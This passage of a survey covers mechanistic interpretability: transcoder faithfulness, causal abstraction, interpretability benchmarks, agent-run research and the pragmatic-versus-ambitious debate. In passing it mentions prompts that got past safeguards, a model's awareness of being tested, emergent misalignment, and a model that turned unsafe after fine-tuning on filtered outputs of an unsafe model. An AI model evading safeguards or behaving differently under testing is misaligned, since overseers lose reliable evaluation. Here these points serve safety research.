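A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs without computing them in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits this warning to Chris Olah. Suppose a layer outputs 2A, and A and B are always equal in the training text. A replacement that outputs A + B will match the layer perfectly on that text. But if an experimenter raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, the layer's output rises by 2 and the replacement's by 1. One proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, penalises the replacement during training for differences in these rates of change.

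*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the rates matched in transcoders for three sizes of Gemma 3. Nearly all of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons. In late layers, the transcoders also matched somewhat less well than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. These results strengthen Arora and colleagues' case for tracing circuits through neurons.

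Comparing internal activations isn't always enough to show that a replacement component works. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders to reproduce the changes that turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Without one part of the training objective, the internal activations still matched closely, but predictions became much worse when the adapters replaced only some of the layers, so the adapters and the original layers did not work well together.

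*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is primarily an explanation of that replacement. It also notes that the California swap is stronger evidence because the original model produced "Sacramento", even though the features came from the transcoder. The two-step route therefore has support that doesn't depend on trusting the transcoder, but most individual edges in the graph lack such support.

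### Standards of evidence

*Causal abstraction* defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

Suppose the proposed algorithm computes a + b first and then adds c. For 1 + 2 + 3, replacing the intermediate sum with the one from 4 + 5 + 6 gives 9 + 3 = 12. A researcher makes the same replacement in the network by copying over the matching activations, and the network passes on that pair of inputs if it also gives 12. The share of pairs on which it passes is its *interchange intervention accuracy*.

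Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends on how researchers match its activations to the algorithm's values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible match can align any network with any algorithm. Using such matches, its experiments reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. Allowing only linear matches avoids this problem but could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

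*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods directly on a benchmark of four tasks and five models. Gradient-based attribution and learned on-off masks were best at finding circuits. The best method for locating an intermediate value was *distributed alignment search*, which uses examples of the value to learn which directions to swap. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. This comparison favours a method trained on examples of the value to be located, so it doesn't show which method is best when nobody knows what the network computes.

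*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition on the same benchmark improved circuits by combining methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable. Methods with nonlinear steps were substantially better at locating intermediate values. But flexible methods can also find matches in random networks, so these gains need to be compared with results on random networks before they count as better explanations.

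A benchmark can't correct a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three levels of claim, using refusal as their example:

- *Association:* activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded there.
- *Intervention:* changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about that change on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.
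- *Counterfactual:* on a particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change would have made it refuse. This is a claim about that one run.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

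*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions from neuroscience. A system may contain information it doesn't use, such as Llama's circle of months, which appears too late for its addition. A part may affect the output without researchers knowing its role. Even when they know each part's role, they still have to show how the parts depend on one another. The paper adds that the choice of unit, such as neuron, feature or circuit, is itself a hypothesis, that explanations should hold across different conditions, and that every result depends on how it was measured.

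Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover their song. The immediate disruption came from disturbing other circuits, so it made the region seem more important than it is. In GPT-2, backup heads can take over when another head is ablated, which makes the ablated head seem less important than it is.

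### Discovery by AI agents

AI agents can now propose and run many of these tests. In *Mechanist*, Wang and colleagues divide the work among agents that form hypotheses, run experiments, verify results and revise whatever fails. The verification agent checks that each reported result comes from a completed experiment, then tests whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models. GPT-5.4 does a separate review before any revision.

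In one of the system's findings, a model was fine-tuned on laboratory advice from an unsafe model, using only answers that a filter had classified as safe. It still gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% after training on safe answers from an ordinary model. This comparison is good evidence of a new behaviour, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

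To measure reliability, Wang and colleagues had the system reproduce 16 published papers, and human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged the results. It did better than Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system. Reproducing known results tests whether an agent can carry out experiments more than whether its new explanations are right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found a similar weakness in its own evaluation, where the agent appeared competitive with human circuit analyses on a score that rewarded agreement with published accounts.

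Two systems from May 2026 use more demanding checks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes an agent that treats each description as a hypothesis and revises it after tests. In one of the weight-sparse transformers from Gao and colleagues, the agent recovered neurons that they had identified by hand, and its descriptions of the neurons it found averaged over 75% accuracy. *MechRL* used reinforcement learning to train a search procedure on 12 behaviours, then applied it to new behaviours without further searching. Its circuits passed tests of whether the behaviour depended on them and whether they were specific to that behaviour.

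Automation can make selection effects worse. If an agent tries a thousand circuits and reports the best score, some of that score will be due to luck. *Same behavior, different mechanism* warns that researchers usually use a score to choose a circuit and then report its size or faithfulness. Measuring the chosen circuit again on new prompts would remove much of this bias.

### Complete explanations or useful tools

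Barez and colleagues describe six orientations within the field. The sharpest disagreement is between *ambitious* interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely, and *pragmatic* interpretability, which judges methods by their results on practical tasks.

Neel Nanda's study of the mod-113 network came closer to complete reverse engineering than most of the other cases. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from that goal. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. He wants projects to have a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure on today's models that stands in for a safety goal.

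The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new methods only when these fail. It also allows curiosity-driven research, provided the work has a time limit and is checked on a proxy task at the end.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned the applications of their theories before they had them. This is a fair point about research as a whole, but it offers little help in choosing between two projects, since people could defend an unproductive project the same way.

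Simon and colleagues give a more specific reason for ambition. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, and compare its future relationship with mechanistic interpretability to that between physics and biology. Such a theory could supply general principles that studies of individual circuits lack. Cammarata's hope that a network becomes easier to interpret as more of it is understood also supports ambition. Neither prediction has yet been fully tested in a large language model.

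Joshi and colleagues accept proxy tasks but ask when success on one will carry over to new conditions. For example, when researchers removed 200 features to reduce invented facts, wrong answers increased. A proxy that counted only how often the model declined to answer would not have shown that increase. Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers design better tests, as it did when they used "@@" to disrupt the character counter.

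The pragmatic side can cite emergent misalignment. Researchers could control it with a simple difference between average activations, without knowing what activates a persona feature, although they already knew which behaviour to look for.
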